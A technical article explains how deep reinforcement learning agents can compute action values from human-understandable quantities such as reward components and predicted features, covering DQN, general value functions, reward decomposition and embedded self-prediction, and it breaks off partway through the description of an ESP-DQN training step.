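# Action values built from human-understandable quantities in deep reinforcement learning

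## Action values and why a single number does not explain a choice

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an available action, and receives a reward, a number that its designers have set up so that a higher total means better behaviour. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for the calculations, and many such agents give each available action a single score, a forecast of reward, and take the action with the highest score. A person who sees only these scores cannot tell why the agent went left instead of right.

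Since the early 2000s, several research groups have built agents whose scores come from quantities a person can name: separate kinds of reward, predictions about the future such as energy use, or properties of the present scene such as the distance between two objects. The benefits of such a design, and the questions it leaves open, are hard to judge without knowing how the score is calculated.

### States, rewards and the action value

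The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

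The agent aims for a high total reward, but later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value. Discounting also keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only its next reward.

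The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted future reward an agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy. An agent with a greedy policy always takes the action with the highest action value. For the best possible policy the action values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation replaces a sum over all future rewards with a one-step lookahead.

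In an invented example, a delivery robot at a junction can go through an aisle or take a bypass, and its discount factor is 0.9. The bypass gives an immediate reward of −1, a penalty for the detour, and always leads to a state where the best next action is worth 10. Its action value is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The aisle has no penalty. It is clear 80% of the time and leads to a state also worth 10, but 20% of the time it is obstructed and the robot ends up in a state worth 2. Its action value is therefore 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 7.56. The greedy policy takes the bypass, whose action value is higher by 0.44.

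### How a deep Q-network learns the numbers

The robot's sums were easy because the probabilities were given, but an agent normally has no access to the transition function. Q-learning, the classic method for this situation, uses the observed outcome instead of averaging over possible outcomes. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent computes the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards it.

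Murphy illustrates this with a column of three squares that has an exit at each end and a reward of 1 only for leaving at the bottom. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update replaces the estimate with its target. The first episode that ends at the bottom exit raises the value of going down from the lowest square to 1. The effect of the reward then moves up one square per episode, so the value of going down becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the middle square in the next episode and 0.81 for the top square in the one after that.

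A table of estimates is enough for three squares but impractical for a video game, where almost every screen is new. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, which they called a deep Q-network or DQN. Its input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It has one output for each action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gives the values of all the actions.

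Training runs as a loop. The agent usually takes the greedy action but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring; Mnih and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer that holds the most recent million frames. It then draws 32 stored steps at random, computes the Q-learning target for each, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between target and output. The buffer lets the agent learn from the same experience many times, and drawing at random makes the steps in each update less alike than consecutive frames would be. If the network currently favours moving left, new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and training only on those data could make the network get stuck there or diverge. Mixing in older steps reduces that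 risk.

The target is still circular, because it contains the output of the same network that the agent is adjusting. The 2013 algorithm left this circularity in place. The better-known 2015 version added a target network, a second copy of the weights that stays fixed during training except for periodic updates to match the current network. Murphy classes this as a heuristic remedy for the instability that can arise when an agent, as in a DQN, approximates its values with a network, builds new estimates on old ones, and trains on data from a policy other than the one it is learning about.

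Learned action values can differ from their definition. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. Their agents' action values therefore do not forecast the game score, and the agents could not distinguish a large gain from a small one. The maximum in the target also distorts the values, because when estimates are noisy, noise has probably raised the highest one. Murphy describes an agent that can stop with a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many further actions, each worth −0.1 on average. Stopping is better, but with that many noisy estimates, one of them will probably look good, and the agent may choose to move on.

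### The same recursion for any feature

The accumulated quantity does not have to be reward. A general value function (GVF) predicts how much of any chosen feature will accumulate under a policy. The feature might be energy used, damage taken, or a 1 for every time step the agent spends in some region. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) described a robot architecture made of many small learners, each of which learns one such prediction. Each learner has its own policy and reward function, which can be unrelated to the robot's main task. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that a mobile robot had learned thousands of these predictions accurately in real time, though all of them were about a single policy.

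For an agent that must choose between actions, the useful form of the GVF takes the action as an input, as the action value does. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, define it for a feature function $F$ and a policy $\pi$ through the recursion

$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a) = F(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, Q_F^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))$$

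This is the Bellman equation with $F$ in place of the reward and the policy's own next action in place of the maximum. There is no maximum because a GVF predicts what will happen if the agent follows a given policy, rather than ranking actions. If the feature is the reward itself, the GVF is the ordinary action value of that policy.

In the junction example, let the feature be the units of battery charge used at each step. Suppose the robot takes the bypass and then follows its policy to the door in two more steps, and the three steps use 3, 1 and 2 units. The calculation starts at the last step, where the GVF is 2, and works backwards. One step earlier the GVF is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and at the junction it is 3 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 5.52. For three steps through a clear aisle, at 1 unit each, the same calculation gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71.

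The figure of 5.52 is lower than the 6 that the robot's battery meter would show because discounting gives later steps less weight. Since the trip always ends, the designer could set the discount factor for this feature to 1 and match the meter exactly, whatever factor the reward uses. A factor of 0 would reduce the GVF to the feature's value at the present step. A GVF also depends on its policy, so if the designer retrains the robot to drive differently after the junction, the correct value changes even if the building stays the same.

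### Why this action and not that one

The difference between the action values 8 and 7.56 could have many explanations. The aisle may be prone to obstruction, as in the example, or it may be longer, or the designers may have set a penalty for driving close to people. Lin and colleagues start from this problem, observing that an agent's two predicted values alone give little insight into its preference, whereas a person would compare meaningful properties of the two futures. They set out to explain why $Q(s,a)$ is greater than $Q(s,b)$ for two particular actions. Such an explanation is called a contrastive explanation.

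What an explanation needs to include depends on the alternative. Both routes end at the same door, so the reward for delivery mostly cancels when they are compared, and the explanation can leave it out even though it may be the largest single item in either action value. If the alternative were staying put, delivery would be most of the explanation. Explaining the number 8 on its own would require covering everything that contributes to it.

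Lin and colleagues point out that differences between two actions' GVFs cannot be relied on to explain a preference if the agent may not have used those GVFs to form it. For this robot, subtracting the GVFs shows that the bypass will draw 2.81 more discounted units of charge than a clear aisle. That difference is real, but it has nothing to do with the choice, because no part of the robot's reward depends on the battery.

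That is one instance of a wider division in the field. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) separate intrinsic interpretability, where designers build a model that people can understand directly, from post-hoc interpretability, where they build a second model to explain an existing one. Here, a post-hoc explanation means one produced by a method that plays no part in the finished agent's choices. One common kind trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent and then presents the tree. Milani and colleagues grant that such trees can reach reasonable fidelity, meaning that they agree well with the agent's actual choices, but the reader then understands the imitation rather than the agent. The tree is trained only on states from the agent's demonstrations and may choose differently from the agent in new ones. They are more critical of systems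 that learn from human-written examples to produce a fluent reason for each action. A plausible reason that isn't grounded in the agent's decision process may raise people's trust without justifying it.

A built-in explanation uses the quantities from which the agent computes its action values, but somebody has to choose those quantities before training starts. Lin and colleagues argue that in many applications, meaningful features already exist or domain experts can supply them with reasonable effort, and that the alternative is usually a heat map over raw pixels that each viewer interprets differently. Their argument seems fair for a simulated lander or a strategy game, where the program already tracks the relevant variables, but it is less obvious for a robot that has only a camera.

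### Three questions for a named quantity

Building the quantity in does not finish the job, however. Of any named quantity inside an agent one can ask:

1. Does the action value depend on it by construction?
2. Does it measure what its label says?
3. Does changing it change the action?

We can tell whether action values are built from the named quantities by looking at the network's design, without running an experiment. Label accuracy, meaning how closely a quantity matches its name, has to be measured. Lin and colleagues care about it because people will assume that the predicted values in an explanation are accurate. They test it by running the agent's own policy forward from a set of test states and comparing the accumulated amounts with the network's predictions. To test whether a quantity can change the action, an experimenter uses an intervention, which means overwriting the quantity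 inside the agent and observing what the agent does.

An action value can depend on a labelled quantity by construction even when that quantity does not match its label. Suppose the delivery robot is rebuilt so that it must compute the value of each route as $Q = P - 0.1B$, where $P$ is labelled "on-time delivery" and $B$ is labelled "battery use", with no discounting of the battery. The bypass actually uses 6 units of battery and the aisle uses 3. The network outputs $P = 9$ and $B = 10$ for the bypass, which gives 8, and $P = 7.86$ and $B = 3$ for the aisle, which gives 7.56. Both values depend on $B$ by construction, but $B$ overstates the bypass's battery use by 4 units.

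Yet the 10 is wrong by 4 units. This could happen if training corrected only the final action value, never $B$ itself, and the network learned to raise $B$ on wet floors, where the robot tends to lose reward for other reasons. $B$ would then carry information that its name does not cover, a fault known as leakage, even though the action value might still be accurate. $B$ also does not affect the choice at this junction. If the battery holds 12 units and an experimenter raises the bypass's $B$ from 0 to 12, the bypass's action value falls only from 9 to 7.8, which is still above the aisle's 7.56. The same intervention might change the action at a junction where the two routes' values are closer, so this test does not show that the robot ignores its battery everywhere.

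The error changes the robot's choice if the weight is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The bypass then has a value of 6 and the aisle 6.96, so the robot takes the aisle. Replacing the false battery estimate of 10 with the true figure of 6 raises the bypass's value to 7.2, and the robot takes the bypass instead. Because the battery estimate is built into the action value and determines the route here, an explanation that cited the bypass's heavy battery use would be faithful to the robot's calculation, even though the bypass actually uses less battery than the robot estimated.

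## Dividing the action value by kind of reward, from 2003

Designers often build a reward by adding up several terms. The delivery robot's reward had a positive term for reaching the door and a negative term for a detour, and OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 learned from more than ten terms, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total, but in reward decomposition the agent receives the terms separately, as reward components. It learns one action value for each component and adds these values up to choose its action.

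### Why the action value splits

Suppose the reward is a sum of components, $R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)$, and the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The middle step only changes the order of addition, which is valid because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts depend on one another. Each $Q_c^{\pi}$ is a GVF whose feature is a reward component. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same result with a weight on each component. They add that a component can be any nonlinear function of the state, so the requirement that components add up is less restrictive than it sounds.

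At the junction, if all later reward comes from delivery, the bypass's value of 8 consists of 9 for delivery and −1 for the detour, while the aisle's 7.56 is all for delivery. The bypass's lead of 0.44 is +1.44 for delivery and −1 for the detour. The robot takes the bypass because its more dependable delivery adds more value than the detour penalty removes.

The derivation holds only if all the components share one policy and one discount factor. An agent's policy changes while it learns, and the main error in the early methods came from evaluating each component under a different policy.

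### Separate learners, separate choices

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents that each have their own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends a central arbitrator its value for every available action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. One advantage over having subagents recommend actions is that the arbitrator can choose a compromise. If one subagent values three actions at 10, 0 and 8 and another values them at 0, 10 and 8, neither would recommend the third action, although its sum of 16 is the highest.

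Russell and Zimdars found that training each subagent by Q-learning on its own reward makes the agent as a whole behave suboptimally. Suppose a robot is one step from a fork, with a red parcel on the left and a blue one on the right. Each parcel is worth 10 to its own subagent, and taking either ends the task. Each subagent's Q-learning target uses the next action that is best for its own reward, which is turning left for the red subagent and right for the blue one. Without discounting, the step to the fork therefore has a value of 10 for each subagent and a sum of 20, though the robot can take only one parcel. The agent would choose the fork over another corridor with a guaranteed reward of 12, even though the fork is really worth 10.

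The problem gets worse if the robot can wait at the fork. With a discount factor of 0.9, each component's value for waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it is calculated as if the robot will take the best turn for that component at the next step. Waiting therefore has a total value of 18, against 10 for either turn. A robot following the greedy policy waits, and because the values are the same at the next step, it waits again. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) credits a 2017 paper by Laroche and colleagues with the formal analysis of the underlying problem, known as the attractor phenomenon.

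Russell and Zimdars solved it with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. The agent takes only one action at a time, so all the subagents learn about the same policy and their values add up correctly.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, went back to taking a separate maximum for each reward component to speed up learning. A single component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier for a network to learn than that of the whole task. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is one network with a separate group of outputs, called a head, for each component. They stated that acting on the sum of the heads is generally not optimal, but they were content with a good policy.

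Van Seijen and colleagues tested HRA on a 10 by 10 grid with ten fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. The agent earned 1 per fruit, and each location had its own head. HRA clearly outperformed a DQN with an identical network. It did best when every head was instead trained to estimate the value of moving at random. Because the heads then all evaluate the same policy, their sum is exactly that policy's action value. Choosing the action with the highest sum still works fairly well in navigation tasks, presumably because a random walk that starts nearer a fruit tends to reach it sooner. They also report above-human performance in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

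With separate maxima, a head predicts the reward the agent would get if it pursued only one fruit. With the random target, it predicts the reward an agent would get by acting at random. Neither target suits an explanation, because neither prediction is about the agent that is actually choosing.

### One next action for all components

In their 2019 paper *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used the idea to explain an agent's choices, which requires every component to be right as well as the total. They objected to HRA because its greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training, and because its components do not describe that policy even when it performs well.

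They object to Sarsa because its components describe a policy that includes the random moves an agent must make to explore while it learns. If the best route runs along a cliff, the cliff component will include falls that the trained agent would never suffer, because it no longer explores. Exploring less does not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

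Their own method, decomposed reward Q-learning or drQ, takes its update rule from earlier work on teams of agents. It first finds the next action with the highest total and then uses that action in every component's target:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a'),\qquad \text{target}_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

HRA's target uses $\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')$ instead of $Q_c(s',a^{+})$. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the two rules and lists another method, RD² (2020), that uses the shared action $a^{+}$.

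At the fork, the two turns tie at 10. If the agent breaks the tie by going left, the values are:

| Action at the fork | Separate maxima: red + blue | Shared action: red + blue |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Turn right | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Wait | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Waiting is now worth less than turning, so the robot turns. The value of the step leading to the fork drops from 20 to the correct 10. An exact tie still leaves the split arbitrary, because the whole 10 would belong to blue if the agent broke the tie the other way.

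The components' targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target, so in a table of values the total is learned as it would be without decomposition. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component in such a table also converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The usual proof for Q-learning does not carry over directly, because the greedy action used in the components' targets keeps changing. After a finite number of updates, however, the component updates start to move the estimates steadily towards the correct values. The theorem does not cover neural networks. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues offer drDQN, a version of DQN, and support it with experiments.

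Fatemi and Tavakoli are more critical of components trained on a shared next action. They argue that such a component does not solve its own Bellman equation and has no meaning, such as the expected return from its own rewards, until it is added to the others. This is a fair description of a component partway through training, and no component is optimal for its own reward. But the 2019 theorem shows that once the policy has settled, each component is the reward of that kind that the whole agent will collect, which is the meaning an explanation needs.

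Juozapaitis and colleagues checked this in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate the true component values. It contains cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. The drDQN agent learned the optimal policy. Its component values were almost exactly right, and so were the Sarsa version's, which suggests that the objection to Sarsa mattered little in this task.

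HRA failed in the same way as the robot at the fork. Standing directly below the treasure, it moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its gold component gave value to every move except the one onto the treasure, because after any other move the agent could still go back for gold. Its treasure component valued those other moves as if the treasure would still be collected later. The total was therefore higher for any move that delayed the end of the episode.

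### Reward difference bars and the minimal sufficient explanation

With correct components, a contrastive explanation is a matter of subtraction. For a preferred action $a_1$ and an alternative $a_2$, the reward difference explanation is the list

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

with one entry per component, usually drawn as a bar chart. Bars above zero are reasons for $a_1$ and bars below zero are reasons against it. Because they add up exactly to the difference between the two action values, the explanation is sound. For the junction, the chart would have a delivery bar of +1.44 and a detour bar of −1.

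A reward with a dozen components produces a dozen bars. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues define the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) as the smallest set of reasons in favour whose sum exceeds the total of the reasons against. Suppose the bars are +6, +1, −4 and −1, so $a_1$ is ahead by 2. The reasons against it total 5, so the MSX is +6 alone. A program can find the set by adding the positive bars from the largest down until their sum exceeds the total against.

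A second set shows why every member of the first is needed. To find it, the program removes the smallest member of the first set, adds up the rest, and finds the fewest negative bars whose combined size exceeds that sum. In the example, removing +6 leaves 0. Either negative bar would exceed 0 in size, so the rule selects the larger, −4. The second set is more informative when the bars are +4, +3, −5 and −1. The reasons against total 6, so the MSX needs both +4 and +3. Without the +3, only 4 remains, which the −5 alone exceeds in size.

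These definitions need contributions that add up, which a model that combines its predictions nonlinearly does not directly provide. They also depend on how the designer divided the reward, and Van Seijen and colleagues note that the same reward function can be divided in infinitely many ways. If a designer splits the component behind the +6 into two that contribute +3 each, the MSX has two members instead of one. If the designer instead merges it with the component behind the −4, the two become a single bar of +2, which hides the conflict between them. The agent could behave identically in all three cases.

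Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their display for people who build agents and left non-experts to a separate user study. They tried it on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The agent receives a reward of 100 for landing safely, a penalty of 100 for crashing, and a small penalty for using fuel. The reward also includes shaping terms, which guide learning by rewarding things like low speed and closeness to the pad.

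The drDQN agent landed reliably. Close to the ground, where the researchers expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of the speed and distance terms. The agent had learned to follow the guidance, and the rewards for the actual goal hardly affected its choices. HRA had a different fault. Some of its components had large positive values even though they could only be penalties. The researchers found that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, had produced small positive errors early on, which later targets amplified. Such errors would be hard to notice if the action value were only a single total.

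### Agents with a separate policy network

The arbitrator and drQ both compare every available action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as engine thrust. Actor-critic methods handle this case with two kinds of network. A critic estimates action values, and an actor outputs the action. Training adjusts the actor to output actions with higher estimated values.

MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output per reward component and sum the outputs to train the actor. SAC-D is their version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. A first attempt performed much worse than SAC, partly because of how SAC limits overestimation, which is to keep two critics and use the lower estimate. If one critic estimates two components at 8 and 2, and the other estimates them at 3 and 6, taking the lower figure for each component gives 3 + 2 = 5, far below either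 critic's total. SAC-D instead takes all its figures from the critic with the lower total, here 3 + 6 = 9. A second change deals with components whose training updates would change the network in conflicting ways. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC across eight simulated control tasks, though its scores varied more.

After training, the actor selects actions without using the critic. The critic's components shaped the actor during training, but overwriting one of them now would not change the next action. The bars therefore show the critic's estimates for an action, and they explain the actor's choice only to the extent that the actor has learned to follow those estimates.

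A large component may also have no bearing on the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by removing it from the total and calculating how much the direction and size of the actor's next improvement would change:

$$I_i=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_a Q-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Since the two totals differ only by that component, its influence depends on how steeply the weighted component rises or falls as the action changes. A component that contributes 100 whatever action the agent takes has an influence of zero.

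They used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. Starting the penalty at a hundredth of its weight and raising it gradually significantly increased forward progress early on. In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms had a large influence throughout training, in line with the 2019 finding.

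The components also helped reveal an error in the value estimates. After touchdown, the predicted value of the landing reward stayed constant while the true value kept changing. The simulator waits many steps before giving that reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the network could not tell how much of the wait remained. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving markedly improved the prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that component values are an agent's estimates under its current policy. Changing a weight and adding up the components again does not show what the agent would do after retraining with that weight.

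### Explaining choices between objects and parts of a scene

Small motor movements are hard to explain even with good components, because a move to the left may be the start of several different plans. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, make each action a complete manoeuvre, such as a grasp, at one pixel of a camera image. For each rewarded property, such as colour or shape, a separate network produces a Q-map, a grid with an action value for every pixel. The robot adds the maps and acts at the pixel with the highest sum, so here the components do determine the action.

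In one example, the robot picks a blue cube with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516, for a total of 1.073. A red cube has 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape, for a total of 0.762. The blue cube's total is higher because of its colour value, as it should be in a task that ranks blue above red. The shape values are harder to explain, because both objects are cubes, yet the red one scores much higher for shape. The red cube may be easier to grasp, picking it may lead to more reward later, or the shape map may be responding to something other than shape. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

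Lu and colleagues also pass the numbers to a language model, which answers questions about the choice in ordinary prose. Their printed example shows how errors can enter at this stage. Another blue cube has a shape value of 0.426, so the chosen cube scores 0.09 higher on shape, but the text given to the language model lists the difference as −0.09. Since the chosen cube also scores slightly lower on colour, the listed differences would make it the worse choice. The error doesn't affect the robot's own sum, but it would mislead a reader who relied on the listed differences.

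A reward bar also doesn't show which part of the scene produced it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, address this with masks, learned filters that keep only the parts of the scene relevant to one component. They train the masks to keep enough information to predict the reward or its long-term value, discard as much else as possible, and overlap little with one another. One variant, Q-Mask, computes each component's action value from the masked scene. The other, R-Mask, uses the masks only to predict the immediate reward and computes the action values from the full scene.

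Lu and colleagues' main example is the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer receives a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state, the R-Mask agent moves left instead of moving left while striking. Moving left has a gopher value of 0.882 and a ground value of 0.683, compared with 0.486 and 0.730 for the alternative. The bars show the differences, +0.396 for the gopher and −0.047 for the ground, and the MSX contains only the gopher. One mask follows the farmer and the gopher, and the other follows the ground. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent is getting into position to strike as the gopher emerges and collect both rewards at once. The agent does receive 0.95 in the next state, but the bars support only the part about the gopher. The rest is their interpretation of the images, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions are subjective.

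The labels also need care, because R-Mask receives only the total reward and learns how to divide it. The researchers had to inspect the trained components to see which represented the gopher and which the ground. In the state with a total reward of 0.95, the components predicted 0.827 and 0.199, close to the actual rewards of 0.8 and 0.15.

Because R-Mask's masks play no part in its action values, Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked scene as from the full one. It did so about 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Q-Mask avoids this gap because it uses its masks to compute action values, but it scored lower in both games (19.75 against 27.86 in Ms. Pac-Man), and its masks looked less distinct. On a four-by-four grid with a monster and a treasure, where the correct masks are known, Q-Mask's masks were much closer to the correct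 ones than R-Mask's. Using masks to compute action values seems to help when the scene is simple, but it made learning harder in the two Atari games.

### Rewards without meaningful parts

All of these methods need a reward that divides into meaningful parts. If an agent earns 1 for winning a board game and 0 otherwise, its reward has only one component. The single bar for that component shows that a move improves the forecast of winning, which the action values already show. Many real tasks also have only one reward component. Lu and colleagues observe that most robotic tasks reward only success or failure, and their method depends on replacing that signal with rewards for separate properties.

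Any reward can be divided arithmetically. Fatemi and Tavakoli split rewards by sign or size to make learning easier, and they show that several copies of the full reward also work if their weights add up to one. Two half-weight copies of the reward for winning would satisfy every equation above, but they would produce two identical bars that don't help explain the move.

A designer could instead add rewards for intermediate goals, such as capturing pieces. That would provide bars that people can name, but it could also change what the agent pursues, as the shaping terms did in Lunar Lander. Reward bars also cannot show anything the reward leaves out, such as the delivery robot's battery use.

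## Embedded self-prediction, 2020: computing action values from predicted futures

Lin and colleagues introduced the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model in 2020. The designer lists the features that people would want an explanation to mention, and the agent learns a general value function (GVF) to predict the future values of each one. The agent calculates its action values from these predictions alone. An explanation can therefore mention battery use, for example, even if battery use is not part of the reward.

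### Named predictions in the middle of the network

An ESP agent has two neural networks, one after the other. The GVF network takes a state and an action and outputs a vector of predictions, $\hat{Q}_F(s,a)$, with one number per feature. The combining function $\hat{C}$ turns that vector into a single action value:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

The hats mark learned estimates. The agent does this calculation for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. The predictions are "embedded" because they are part of the calculation, and they are "self-predictions" because each one estimates what will happen if the agent follows its own greedy policy after the action. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) uses "self-predictive" differently, to describe agents that learn to predict their own internal representation of the next state, which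 need not mean anything to a person.

The model suits tasks whose reward has no meaningful parts. Lin and colleagues built such a task, a two-player strategy game called Tug of War, in which each player buys soldiers for a top and a bottom lane and tries to destroy the enemy base in either lane. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The smaller of their two ESP agents for this game computes the value of a purchase from 17 predictions, such as the damage one type of enemy soldier will do to the agent's top base.

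The combining function receives only the vector of predictions, so any difference between two actions' values must come from a difference in their predictions. An individual prediction may still have no effect on any choice, because training could produce a combining function that ignores that feature.

### Why a prediction beside the agent is not enough

A forecast of the delivery robot's battery use can explain its route only if the robot used the forecast to choose it. A separate forecasting network trained beside an ordinary DQN doesn't meet this condition, however accurate it is, because the DQN would choose the same actions without it. If the two networks shared some early layers, the battery training would influence those layers, but the DQN would still not compute its action values from the forecast.

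In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained a network with separate outputs for choosing an action and for answering questions about a small grid world, such as which squares the agent can reach within a given number of steps. When he trained it only on the questions, the predicted and true sets of reachable squares overlapped by 99%, but the agent's return was 0.31. Training only on control raised the return to 0.89 and lowered the overlap to 72%. The low return in the first case is unsurprising, since that version wasn't trained on reward. Still, the result is a warning against judging an agent's reasons for acting by the accuracy of another output of the same network.

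Lin and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2018 method that simulates the policy whenever someone asks for an explanation and extracts properties from the simulated future. Simulation can be impractical or impossible, and its results are not tied to the calculation that produced the preference. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often confused these. An ESP agent uses its predictions of outcomes to choose actions, so an explanation of either the predictions or the behaviour is somewhat relevant to the other.

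### Relatives that use a weighted sum

Reward decomposition is a special case of ESP in which the features are the reward components and the combining function is a known sum that needs no training. At the other extreme, setting the features' discount factor to zero reduces each GVF to the feature's present value, so the model becomes $\hat{Q}(s,a)=\hat{C}(F(s,a))$. This is the traditional way of giving an agent hand-made features. The combining function must then learn what the present features imply for the future, whereas with a larger discount factor the GVFs already predict much of this.

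The closest relative is successor features, from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that each step's reward is a weighted sum of features, $r=\phi\cdot w$. The weights do not change over time, so they can move outside the expected total:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\phi_t\cdot w\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_t\Big]\cdot w=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

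The vector $\psi$ contains one GVF for each feature. Barreto and colleagues wanted it for transfer, the reuse of learning when the reward changes. One of their examples is a producer with a stable production line and varying prices. If an action leads to a discounted total of 10 chairs and 2 tables, its value is 18 when chairs sell for 1 and tables for 4. If the price of a table rises to 10, the value becomes 30 without any new learning. This is the action's value under the old policy, which may no longer be the best one. Their agent therefore stores several policies, recalculates all their action values at the new prices, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

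Successor features break the action value down exactly, but the breakdown need not be readable, since the agent may learn the features as well as the weights. The weighted sum is also restrictive. According to *Successor Feature Representations* (2021), the possible error in the action value grows with the distance between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. A designer can partly get around this restriction before the features accumulate. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car crash, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force of impact. Adding injury risk as a separate feature solves that problem, but once the features have accumulated, successor features allow only weighted sums.

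An earlier system, *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2016), used predictions that may be easier to read. For each action, it forecast the change in chosen measurements at several fixed times ahead, and its experiments weighted those changes by a vector representing the current goal. All these methods compute the action value as a weighted sum of predictions, whereas ESP can combine its predictions with any network. Lin and colleagues consider that freedom necessary when it is hard to find features whose weighted sum supports a good policy.

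### One training step of ESP-DQN

Lin and colleagues train the model with ESP-DQN, a variant of the DQN. Both networks have a target copy, and the replay buffer stores the features of each step along with its reward. They write $\beta$ for the reward's discount factor and keep $\gamma$ for the features'. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, usually greedily and sometimes at random, and stores the state, action, reward, features and next state.
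2. It draws a random batch of stored steps. For each one, it uses the target copies to find the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest value in the next state $s'$.
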